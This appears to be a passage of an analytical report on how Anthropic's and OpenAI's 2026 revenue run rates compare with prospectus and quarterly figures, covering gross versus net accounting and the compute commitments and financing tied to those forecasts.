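The figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 match within 5%. The two year-end run rates are higher than the quarterly averages, as expected, because sales were growing and the run rates describe sales about a month after the middle of the quarter. The $9 billion run rate for the end of 2025 was, if anything, low for a company growing so fast. The 28 days it was based on included Christmas, when many office workers were presumably not using Claude.

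Anthropic chose when to announce most of its run rates, yet they were not well above the quarterly averages. They would have been if it had waited for exceptionally good weeks before each announcement.

### Why the first quarter of 2026 doesn't match

The run rate Anthropic announced on February 12, 2026 was 26% below the first quarter's average pace. The announcement came almost exactly at mid-quarter, so its date alone doesn't explain the gap.

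The 28-day sample is part of the explanation. A run rate announced on February 12 averages sales since mid-January, so it reflects the pace around January 29, two weeks earlier. When sales grow by 37% to 55% a month, the pace rises by about a fifth in two weeks. The rest comes from acceleration. Sales grew so much in late February and March that the quarter's average was far above the pace at its midpoint.

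A rough reconstruction shows that this is enough:

1. Move each announced run rate back 14 days, to the middle of its sample. The $9 billion then applies to December 17, the $14 billion to January 29 and the $30 billion to March 23.
2. Assume a constant growth rate between each pair of dates.
3. Add up the sales from January 1 to March 31.

The total is $4.7 billion, which is what Anthropic reported. Without step 1, the same method gives $3.9 billion. For the second quarter, the method gives about $12.1 billion, which is 5% too high, though that result depends on when in May the run rate passed $47 billion.

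The mismatch therefore arose because the run rate understated how fast Anthropic was selling. Anthropic grew so quickly that even a four-week sample, which is meant to be short enough to reflect a growing business's current sales, was badly out of date.

### Which figures an auditor has examined

An S-1 must contain audited annual accounts. Anthropic's annual revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to the summary of the filing in *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). Rijo noted that the interim statements for 2026 are unaudited.

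The closest matches in the table therefore compare two sets of unaudited numbers from the same company. This is weaker than an independent check, but directors and underwriters can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so they have strong reasons to get the quarterly accounts right. The run rates also fit the audited figure for 2025. Joining them up in the same way as above gives $4.3 billion to $4.5 billion, slightly less than the audited $4.585 billion.

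The comparison can't settle how Anthropic should count sales through cloud platforms. Anthropic books them gross, and the close match between its run rates and its prospectus suggests that the run rates also count them gross. According to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), this inflates Anthropic's headline figures relative to those of competitors that report net.

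### Ed Zitron's reconstruction

Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, estimated Anthropic's sales from its run rates more than a year before the prospectus appeared. He suspected that companies publicized run rates so that people would mistake them for a year's sales. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At (2025), he collected every run rate he could find in the press and divided each by 12 to get a month's revenue. He had a figure for every month of 2025 up to July except April, and he filled gaps by assuming steady percentage growth between the months on either side. For example, if revenue was $150 million in March and $250 million in May, his estimate for April would be about $194 million.

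Zitron's total for January to July 2025 was about $1.5 billion. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. A $5 billion run rate implies about $0.42 billion more for July, bringing the total to about $1.58 billion, so Zitron's figure was about 5% too low.

His next estimate was closer still. In October 2025, in Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, he compared Anthropic's cloud bills with its estimated revenue through September. A daily.dev summary of the post gives the revenue estimate as $2.55 billion, and the prospectus figure is $2.545 billion. Some of that precision must be luck, since errors in different months can cancel out, but his estimate was almost exactly right even though he had only press reports to work from.

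Zitron was much worse at predicting future revenue. In the summer of 2025, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic thought its run rate might reach $9 billion by the end of the year. Zitron called this "total bullshit", but the run rate did reach about $9 billion. He was confident only that revenue for 2025 would exceed $2 billion. It exceeded $4 billion, the figure The Information had described as Anthropic's optimistic projection. Zitron had also argued that growth was slowing, which was true for the rest of 2025, but growth of 16% a month still took the run rate from $5 billion to $9 billion.

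His complaint about how people read run rates is also justified. Anyone who read the $5 billion run rate from August 2025 as a year's sales overestimated what Anthropic had sold so far that year by a factor of about three.

### The run rates as forecasts

Zitron's mistake was common, because each of Anthropic's year-end run rates was far below the next year's sales. InterCapital puts the run rate in January 2024 at about $87 million, and revenue that year was 4.4 times as much. The run rate at the end of 2024 was $1 billion, only 22% of the $4.6 billion Anthropic sold in 2025. At the end of 2025 the run rate was $9 billion, and Anthropic sold $33.2 billion in the next nine months.

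Assuming that the run rate would keep growing at the previous year's pace worked better, but not reliably. The run rate grew about 11.5-fold during 2024, and putting that factor into the formula for next year's revenue gives $4.3 billion for 2025, which was only 6% too low. It grew ninefold during 2025, which gives about $33 billion for 2026, but Anthropic had already sold that much by the end of September.

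Over a few weeks, the run rate was a good guide to revenue. Anthropic's run rate in May was $47 billion, which is equivalent to $11.75 billion a quarter. Its actual revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, within 2% of that figure. The company had expected $10.9 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026) on June 1, and actual revenue was 6% higher.

Anthropic's growth has since slowed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that quarterly revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Even the 47% overstates growth during the third quarter, because much of the increase reflects growth that had taken place by July. Ehsan calculated that the run rate was about $71 billion on September 30, only 9% above the July figure.

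Anthropic said price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that sum back would raise the third quarter's growth only to 52%, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed disappointing models and stronger competition, and mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer. He thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

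The run rate did rise by about 14% in October. Whether that was a recovery or one good month makes an enormous difference to any forecast. The table applies the formula for next year's revenue to the $81 billion run rate, using growth measured over different periods:

| Growth measured over | Growth factor | Revenue in the 12 months from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The year to the third quarter of 2026 (revenue) | 12.3 | $364 billion |
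| October 2026 | 4.9 | $198 billion |
| July to October 2026 | 2.4 | $130 billion |
| July to September 2026 | 1.7 | $107 billion |
| No further growth | 1 | $81 billion |

All these forecasts except the last start from the same run rate and use real growth figures. Cape Fear Advisors found a similarly wide range before Anthropic disclosed October's run rate. They calculated revenue of $193 billion for the next year using the slowest of eight growth rates they measured in the filing, but only $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued. October's run rate makes the lower figure less likely, since Anthropic would now reach about that total without growing.

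The growth factor of 2.4 seems the most reasonable of these as a central guess because it covers both the weak late summer and the strong October, but it is based on only three months of evidence. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply. Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. This one is almost certainly right, but Anthropic did not say when growth would slow or by how much.

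Anthropic's future revenue depends heavily on models it has yet to release. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers evidently move to new models quickly. This helps Anthropic when its latest model is the best available, but its revenue could fall within months if a competitor's is better.

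Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The fourth-quarter accounts will be the first that can test the October run rate. If sales stayed at October's pace, revenue for the quarter would be about $20.4 billion. A lower figure would mean that sales fell in November or December.

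### What 900% retention leaves unknown

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of September 30, 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much.

Anthropic sold about $2.7 billion in the year to September 2025 and $35.3 billion in the year after. If its ninefold figure covers all customers and compares two full years, existing customers would have spent nine times $2.7 billion, or about $25 billion, in the later year. They would then have supplied 70% of that year's revenue, and new customers the remaining $11 billion or so.

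New accounts can inflate retention, though, as they did at Snowflake. The effect could be extreme if Anthropic, unlike Snowflake, includes customers who joined late in the first year. A customer that started on September 1, 2025, and has spent $10,000 a month ever since would show retention of 1,200%.

Retention lags behind changes in usage, so the 900% figure is consistent with the slow growth between July and September and is almost no help in predicting the next year. It also doesn't show how many customers left.

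The number of customers that had paid at least $100,000 in the past twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. About 1,900 of them had paid at least $1 million and 250 at least $10 million. This is good evidence that demand is broad. But the count combines new customers with existing ones whose bills had grown past $100,000, and many were probably existing ones, given the high retention.

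These large customers accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74%, of the year's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. The annual total doesn't show how many of these smaller customers have already left.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none supplied more than 10%. Their combined share fell from an implied figure of about 29% in the first half of the year to 21% in the third quarter. At that third-quarter share, revenue would drop by about 10% if all five halved their use, which would take more than $8 billion off the October run rate.

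That could happen if large customers came to see Anthropic as a competitor. Sacra, citing Forbes, notes that Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling its own product for reviewing contracts. Cursor, which Zitron had identified as Anthropic's largest customer in 2025, competes with Claude Code. Revenue from such companies also depends on how long their own customers stay, which Anthropic can't control.

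Contracts offer little protection against any of this. As of September 30, customers had committed to buy $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. Even if all of that were due within a year, it would cover only 17% of the October run rate. The equivalent figure for Snowflake in January 2022 was 94%. Anthropic has committed to spend many times more on computing capacity than its customers have committed to spend with it, so it would bear most of the cost if customers cut back.

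## OpenAI's autumn 2026 figures

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026, so outsiders knew its sales only from leaks and from what it told investors. In late September, news outlets put its run rate for that month at almost $70 billion. Nine days later, they lowered that figure to about $50 billion.

### From $70 billion to $50 billion

Axios published the higher figure on September 29, and CNBC gave it as $68 billion. On October 8 the Financial Times put the run rate at the end of September close to $50 billion, citing documents that OpenAI's backers had received, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

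OpenAI gave investors the two figures at separate events, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reports that investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, and that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

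That explanation does not account for OpenAI's answer when the Financial Times asked about the $70 billion in September. The company called it a "net" figure, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted in *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026). If so, OpenAI mislabeled the number, and readers of the September stories could not have known.

The Nasdaq fell 1.25% on October 8, its worst day since mid-August, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Oracle, which has large contracts to supply OpenAI with computing, fell 5.5%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8%, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 2.9%. The market had opened lower that morning, so OpenAI wasn't the only cause, but the losses grew after the Financial Times published its story.

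### One $100 sale through a cloud partner

When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue for some of its sales through cloud companies.

The two companies also have very different contracts. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to the Reuters analysis in KSL. OpenAI receives only about 20% when Microsoft sells its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. For a $100 sale, that gives:

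| | Anthropic's model, through a cloud partner | OpenAI's model, through Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company keeps | $16 | $80 |
| Developer keeps | $84 | $20 |
| Revenue the developer books | $100 | $20 |
| Partner's share, booked as a cost | $16 | none |

If OpenAI switched to Anthropic's method, it would book $100 of revenue and $80 of cost on the Azure sale. Its revenue from the sale would be five times as high, but its profit would be the same.

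"Net" is also a loose description of OpenAI's total. OpenAI counts the whole payment as revenue when a customer buys from it directly, although in early 2026 it was passing a fifth of its revenue to Microsoft. The $50 billion therefore probably includes some money that OpenAI doesn't keep.

US accounting rules let a company book the full price of a sale as revenue if it is the principal, meaning that it controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that arranges the sale for someone else is an agent and books only its fee. For example, a hotel that sells a $100 room through a travel site is usually the principal, so it books $100, while the site books a commission. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* that whether a company is the principal depends largely on who controls the customer relationship and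 who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

Anthropic considers itself the principal when a cloud company sells its models, while OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal for sales on Azure. Both treatments comply with GAAP. McKenna noted that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the arguments they make to the SEC.

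The contracts help explain why OpenAI's two figures were so far apart. If its partners kept 80% of what customers paid, a gap of $18 billion to $20 billion means they were selling OpenAI's models at a pace of about $22 billion to $25 billion a year. If they kept only 16%, they would have had to sell at least $112 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's entire run rate. Most of the gap therefore probably came from Microsoft. But OpenAI has not published a breakdown, and the source who explained the figure to CNBC mentioned partnerships with companies like Nvidia, an odd example of an AI model reseller.

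### The $8 billion claim about Anthropic

In April 2026, five months before OpenAI gave investors a grossed-up figure, it criticized Anthropic for grossing up its revenue. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's run rate "inflated" in an internal memo, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic had no immediate comment. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI put the overstatement at about $8 billion, which would have reduced Anthropic's run rate from $30 billion to $22 billion, below OpenAI's $24 billion.

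The $8 billion looks about three times too large. Anthropic's partners accounted for about half of its revenue in 2025, and 16% of half is 8%, or $2.4 billion on $30 billion. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances similarly told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by 6–10%. OpenAI's claim would be right only if the partners kept more than half of the money they took in.

Two days before the memo, *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) used the same number with a different meaning. It reported a discrepancy of up to $8 billion, based on how much OpenAI would add to its own run rate if it counted revenue gross. This meaning fits the contracts much better, since it requires Azure and similar partners to have been selling about $10 billion a year of OpenAI's models.

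Putting both companies on the same basis changes the ranking. The table uses the 8% deduction for Anthropic and the full $8 billion addition for OpenAI in April. For September it uses Anthropic's run rate of about $71 billion.

| Run rate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, gross | $30 billion | up to $32 billion |
| April 2026, net | about $28 billion | about $24 billion |
| September 2026, gross | about $71 billion | $68–70 billion |
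| September 2026, net | about $65 billion | about $50 billion |

OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Anthropic on gross revenue in April, but it was behind on net revenue, the measure Dresser preferred. By September the companies were almost level on gross revenue, and OpenAI was about a quarter behind on net. Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion with Anthropic's $71 billion would have exaggerated the gap, but most of it would have remained after correcting for the accounting.

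### Checking the $50 billion against third-quarter revenue

The lower figure can be tested against OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. That was $10 billion, up almost 50% from $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter implies an annual pace of roughly $40 billion at mid-quarter. If sales grow by 50% in a quarter, they grow by about 22% in half a quarter (√1.5 ≈ 1.22), so the annual pace at the end of September should have been about $49 billion. This agrees with the run rate of almost $50 billion. To end the quarter at a pace of $70 billion, OpenAI would have needed about $14 billion of revenue in the quarter.

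The agreement is a little less exact if OpenAI still uses the four-week sample that The Information described in March, because at the end of September that sample would reflect the pace in the middle of the month. Smooth growth would then give a run rate of about $46 billion. But growth evidently sped up during the summer, because OpenAI told investors that its run rate rose 77% over the quarter, which implies about $28 billion at the end of June. Steady growth from there to $50 billion would produce $9.5 billion of revenue if the two figures measure the pace on the last day of each quarter, and $10.4 billion if they are four-week averages. The reported $10 billion falls in between.

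OpenAI's method for calculating the figure is still uncertain. Landymore, relaying the Wall Street Journal, described a different method, which combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage (*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). The two methods give nearly the same answer for monthly subscriptions and steady usage, but they could differ more for advertising, which is neither a subscription nor usage that a customer pays for.

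Albergotti warned in April that leaked revenue figures rarely match what companies report after going public. OpenAI hasn't gone public, and its run rate and quarterly revenue are both unaudited. The match still shows that the $50 billion comes from the same accounts as the $10 billion, which nobody could say of the $70 billion.

### Two months without growth

On December 3 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. One of the Journal's sources said the figure was about 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook.

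Growth came in bursts over the year. The first figure below comes from the Reuters story, and the June figure is calculated from the 77% rise. The growth rates are approximate.

| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Growth per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion | |
| February | $25 billion | 12% |
| End of June | about $28 billion | 3% |
| End of September | about $50 billion | 21% |
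| End of November | about $50 billion | 0% |

Someone forecasting from the September figure would have had little warning that growth would slow. At the third quarter's growth rate, the run rate would have multiplied almost tenfold in a year, and the formula for next year's revenue gives $193 billion. Third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier, and a growth factor of 3 gives $91 billion. At the autumn's slower pace, next year's revenue would be $50 billion.

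OpenAI's executives also expected too much, even though they had far more information than outsiders. If their outlook was for the end of November, a 20% shortfall means they expected about $62 billion, or growth of about 12% a month. They had already assumed that growth would slow to little more than half its summer rate.

The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company hoped. The model's reception can explain only part of the problem, because OpenAI released it in mid-November and sales had apparently been weak since the start of October.

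Competition is a better explanation for the whole period. Anthropic was strong among business customers, and Forlini also pointed to new models from Google and Amazon, although these arrived too late to affect October. OpenAI's price cuts may have mattered too. Bloomberg had named them among the reasons for the summer's growth, along with new models and a push into AI agents. A price cut can bring a one-time increase in customers, but the company then needs still more usage to keep growing at the lower prices.

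OpenAI did not dispute the flat run rate in its reply. A spokesperson said the company was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, that advertising was "scaling rapidly", and that cybersecurity offered new opportunities. The company also said its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. That is good evidence of growth over the summer, but the report was about October and November. OpenAI had more than $130 billion of cash at the end of September, so a weak quarter did not threaten its survival.

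On December 4, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and CoreWeave's fell 12%. Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so it is hard to tell to what extent the declines were due to OpenAI.

The flat run rate is at least consistent with the company's projection of about $35 billion in revenue for 2026. Second-quarter revenue was 18% higher than first-quarter revenue, which implies about $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $22.4 billion for the first nine months. Three more months at an annualized pace of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion, bringing the year's total to $34.9 billion.

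### The advertising run rate after Cyber Monday

At an industry event in early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the advertising business that OpenAI mentioned in its reply had a run rate of $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The run rate had been $2 billion before the holidays. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping, when retailers compete for advertising space.

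The timing suggests that the $3 billion annualizes that one day, though EconoTimes does not give the sample. The daily sums are small:

$3 billion / 365 = $8.2 million a day

$2 billion / 365 = $5.5 million a day

An extra $2.7 million on a single Monday was therefore enough to add $1 billion to the run rate. Suppose that Cyber Monday brought in $8.2 million and every other day brought in $5.5 million. The reported figure would depend almost entirely on the sample:

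| Sample ending on Cyber Monday | Advertising run rate |
|---|---|
| 1 day × 365 | $3.00 billion |
| 7 days × 52 | $2.14 billion |
| 28 days × 13 | $2.03 billion |

If the $3 billion annualized figure came from a four-week sample with 27 ordinary days, Cyber Monday would have had to bring in about $83 million, 15 times as much as a normal day. A four-week sample could produce that figure only if advertisers spent much more throughout November.

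Friar mentioned the holiday spike and the earlier figure, so her audience could judge the number for themselves. But the Korean report on the Journal's story left out Cyber Monday and gave $3 billion as the level ChatGPT advertising had reached.

Advertising was growing fast even without the spike, since its run rate had been only $1 billion in August. But it was too small to change OpenAI's overall position. Including the spike, advertising had grown by $2 billion a year since August, while OpenAI's total run rate was $50 billion and the company was about $12 billion short of its outlook.

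### Whether the labels or the sales were wrong

Zitron's October essay takes its title from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He called the AI industry's run rates "made up numbers" that serve only the companies and their investors, and he blamed journalists for repeating them. He mainly objected that annualizing makes sense for subscriptions and steady contracts but means little for revenue from usage. He also argued that companies choose the best possible period to annualize, so a run rate can't show whether revenue is rising or falling.

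The advertising figure supports his point about the choice of period, but the $50 billion figure does not. A run rate taken from an unusually good few weeks would have been well above the pace implied by the quarter's revenue, and the $50 billion was not. Although a single run rate can't show the direction of sales, two can if the company calculates them the same way. Investors learned from two run rates that OpenAI had stopped growing, weeks before any quarterly accounts could have shown it.

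Zitron also relayed a claim from the newsletter Irrational Analysis that Anthropic's backers had calculated its July run rate by multiplying the revenue of July 31 by 365, because the usual 28-day figure showed growth slowing. This is weak evidence, since the newsletter's writer admitted to not remembering either number. Anthropic's July run rate of $65 billion is also consistent with its third-quarter revenue.

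In April, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were in an "accounting arms race" and that neither reported on a basis that would "survive a Big Four audit", according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. The remark is true in the narrow sense that nobody audits a run rate, but Anthropic's prospectus later included audited annual accounts, and its run rates were in line with them.

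However, none of these critics showed that OpenAI had invented customers or counted sales that never happened. OpenAI's explanation was that people and businesses were spending at a pace of nearly $70 billion a year on its models, and that its own share was about $50 billion. Both numbers can be right if they are labeled correctly. I find this explanation more convincing than the comparison with Enron, mainly because the $50 billion agrees with the quarterly revenue.

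Mislabeling gross revenue as net can still cost investors a lot of money. In October OpenAI was discussing a funding round that would value it at about $1.4 trillion. That is 20 times a run rate of $70 billion but 28 times one of $50 billion, so an investor who mistook the $70 billion figure for net revenue would have thought the shares cheaper than they were. Losses also look smaller relative to gross revenue. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, or 109% of revenue. If its gross revenue was 40% higher, the same loss would be 78% of it.

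Whether gross or net revenue is the better figure depends on what an investor wants to know. Gross revenue is arguably more useful for judging demand for AI chips, because a customer who uses OpenAI's models through Azure needs computing power just as a direct customer does. The correction in October did not reduce that demand. Net revenue matters for judging whether OpenAI can pay Oracle and CoreWeave, because the money Microsoft keeps is not available to pay them. Those two companies' shares fell further than Nvidia's, but one day's prices are weak evidence that investors were drawing this distinction.

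OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. If it quotes a run rate in its prospectus, the SEC's guidance will call for it to define the figure, and investors will then be able to see which partner sales the figure includes.

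## Compute spending and purchase commitments

Model developers base their orders for computing capacity partly on forecasts of their own revenue. Their suppliers then use those orders to forecast sales, and people cite the totals as further evidence that AI will keep growing. In 2026 those totals ranged from a few billion dollars to several trillion, mostly because they measured different things.

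### Four figures for one data center

A typical data center that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on the AI industry.) Suppose that a cloud company builds one, and a model developer agrees to rent all of it for five years at $12 billion a year. Four figures describe the deal:

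| Figure | What it counts | On the day they sign | After a year of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | The cloud company's purchases of buildings, chips and other equipment | $38 billion planned | $38 billion spent |
| Purchase commitment | Rent the developer has promised for future years | $60 billion | $48 billion |
| Compute spending | The developer's computing costs for one quarter | $0 | $3 billion ($12 billion annualized) |
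| Capacity in operation | Chips at work | None | 1 gigawatt |

Adding the capital spending to the commitment would give $98 billion for a single data center, but that total would count the building twice, because the rent pays for it. Both figures are also largest on the day of signing, before any chip is running.

### Anthropic's $895.4 billion

Anthropic's figures are just as far apart. Its amended prospectus of November 2, 2026, put purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, Rijo reported. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace of $17.0 billion a quarter. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts compute spending in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion annualized. Capital spending was only $482 million in the whole first half of the year because Anthropic rents most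 of its computers, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

Some of the contracts that add up to thirteen years of revenue run until 2045, which makes the total less alarming than it sounds. By November 10 the total had reached $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this was due in the twelve months after September 30, and Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

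The $70.7 billion equals 87% of the $81 billion run rate for October, so Anthropic would have little left for anything else if its revenue stopped growing. In the third quarter, compute costs were just under 60% of revenue. Keeping them at that share would require about $120 billion of revenue over the year, slightly less than the $130 billion Anthropic would earn if it kept growing at its July-to-October rate.

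After that, the commitments average at least $117 billion a year through 2030, more than October's entire run rate. To keep compute at the same share of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $200 billion a year, two and a half times October's pace. Another year of growth at the July-to-October rate would almost be enough, but Anthropic would have to sustain those sales for years, and most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old.

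Ordering too little compute is also expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than capacity it had booked years ahead. The company gave this as one of two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion even with the expensive compute.

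The total also includes contracts that Anthropic might be able to cancel. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the first version of the prospectus. Of that, $441 billion (70%) was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic held about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, so one bad year wouldn't stop it from paying, though several might.

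### The cloud companies and Nvidia

The cloud companies that own the data centers do most of the capital spending on AI. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the 2026 total for the largest ones at nearly $700 billion. By October, Fortune reported, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion for those four alone. Some of this money goes to leases and power contracts for later years, and some maintains existing systems, so the total doesn't measure the computing power bought in 2026.

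The chipmaker Nvidia announced on November 17 that its revenue for the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centers. Multiplying by four gives a run rate of $463 billion. This is good evidence of how many chips Nvidia has sold, but the cloud companies' capital spending includes much of the same money, so the two totals overlap.

Model developers use less of this capacity than the headlines suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated their shares at the end of 2025, including chips they rented:

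| Developers | Share of the world's working AI compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–15% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20–30% |
| Those three plus the AI labs at Google and Meta | Probably under half |

The rest ran smaller developers' models, open models and many systems unrelated to chatbots, such as the software that chooses posts and ads for Instagram. These estimates are rough. For example, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the high estimate for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the low one.

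The leading developers account for a larger share of growth in compute than of existing compute. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would then account for 30% of the capacity added in the first year and use about 80% of all compute within five years. By then, their revenue forecasts would determine most of the demand for AI chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple what it spent the previous year, so growth on that scale has already happened.

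### How one expectation becomes several figures

A cloud company that invests in a model developer is funding a customer that will spend much of the money on its cloud services. Lucent did something similar when it lent telecom carriers the money to buy its equipment. But the developer doesn't have to repay an investment as it would a loan, and the investor gains if the developer's value rises.

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are the best documented. The terms below come from Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, and the capacity target from Epoch AI:

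1. Amazon invests another $5 billion in Anthropic and agrees to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic's cash goes up.
2. Anthropic commits to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. This adds to Anthropic's purchase commitments and to the sales that AWS has under contract.
3. Amazon builds data centers and fills them with Trainium, its own AI chip, aiming to have one gigawatt running for Anthropic in 2026. This adds to Amazon's capital spending.
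4. Anthropic uses the chips and pays for them. The payment is a cost for Anthropic and revenue for AWS.
5. Amazon resells Anthropic's models through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models. This adds to Anthropic's revenue.
6. As Anthropic's sales grow, investors value it more highly, and Amazon records a gain on its stake. By June 2026 the stake was worth about $74 billion on paper.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than from its advertising business in one quarter of early 2026. Google also owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with computing and resells its models.

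Anthropic's commitments, AWS's contracted sales, Amazon's capital spending and the value of Amazon's stake all depend on the same forecast, that customers will pay much more for Claude in future years. They are therefore not four independent signs that demand for AI will grow. If the forecast is wrong, all four figures will prove too high.

Amazon's new investment in Anthropic, at most $25 billion, could return to Amazon as payments to AWS, but it would cover no more than a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend there. Anthropic's customers could currently supply the rest, since they paid $17.0 billion in the third quarter, while compute cost nearly $10 billion. OpenAI depends more on investors, because its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue.

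### The Bank of England's warning

On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank said that this financing was tying together parts of the global financial system, making trouble in one part more likely to spread to another. It also credited AI investment with supporting global growth.

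The Bank was concerned about scale as well as circularity. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put the total exposure of six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) at just over $4 trillion. That figure combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. It is not a loss or a year's spending, so comparing it with a run rate would be a mistake.

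Cloud companies are borrowing more because they are running out of their own money to invest. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The Bank of England expected large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

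Debt can turn a mistaken forecast into a wider problem. If a developer's sales disappoint and it can't pay the cloud company it rents computing power from, that company still owes interest on the money it borrowed to build the data center. The cloud company's bonds then lose value, and the insurers and pension funds that hold them lose money even if they never bought shares in an AI company.

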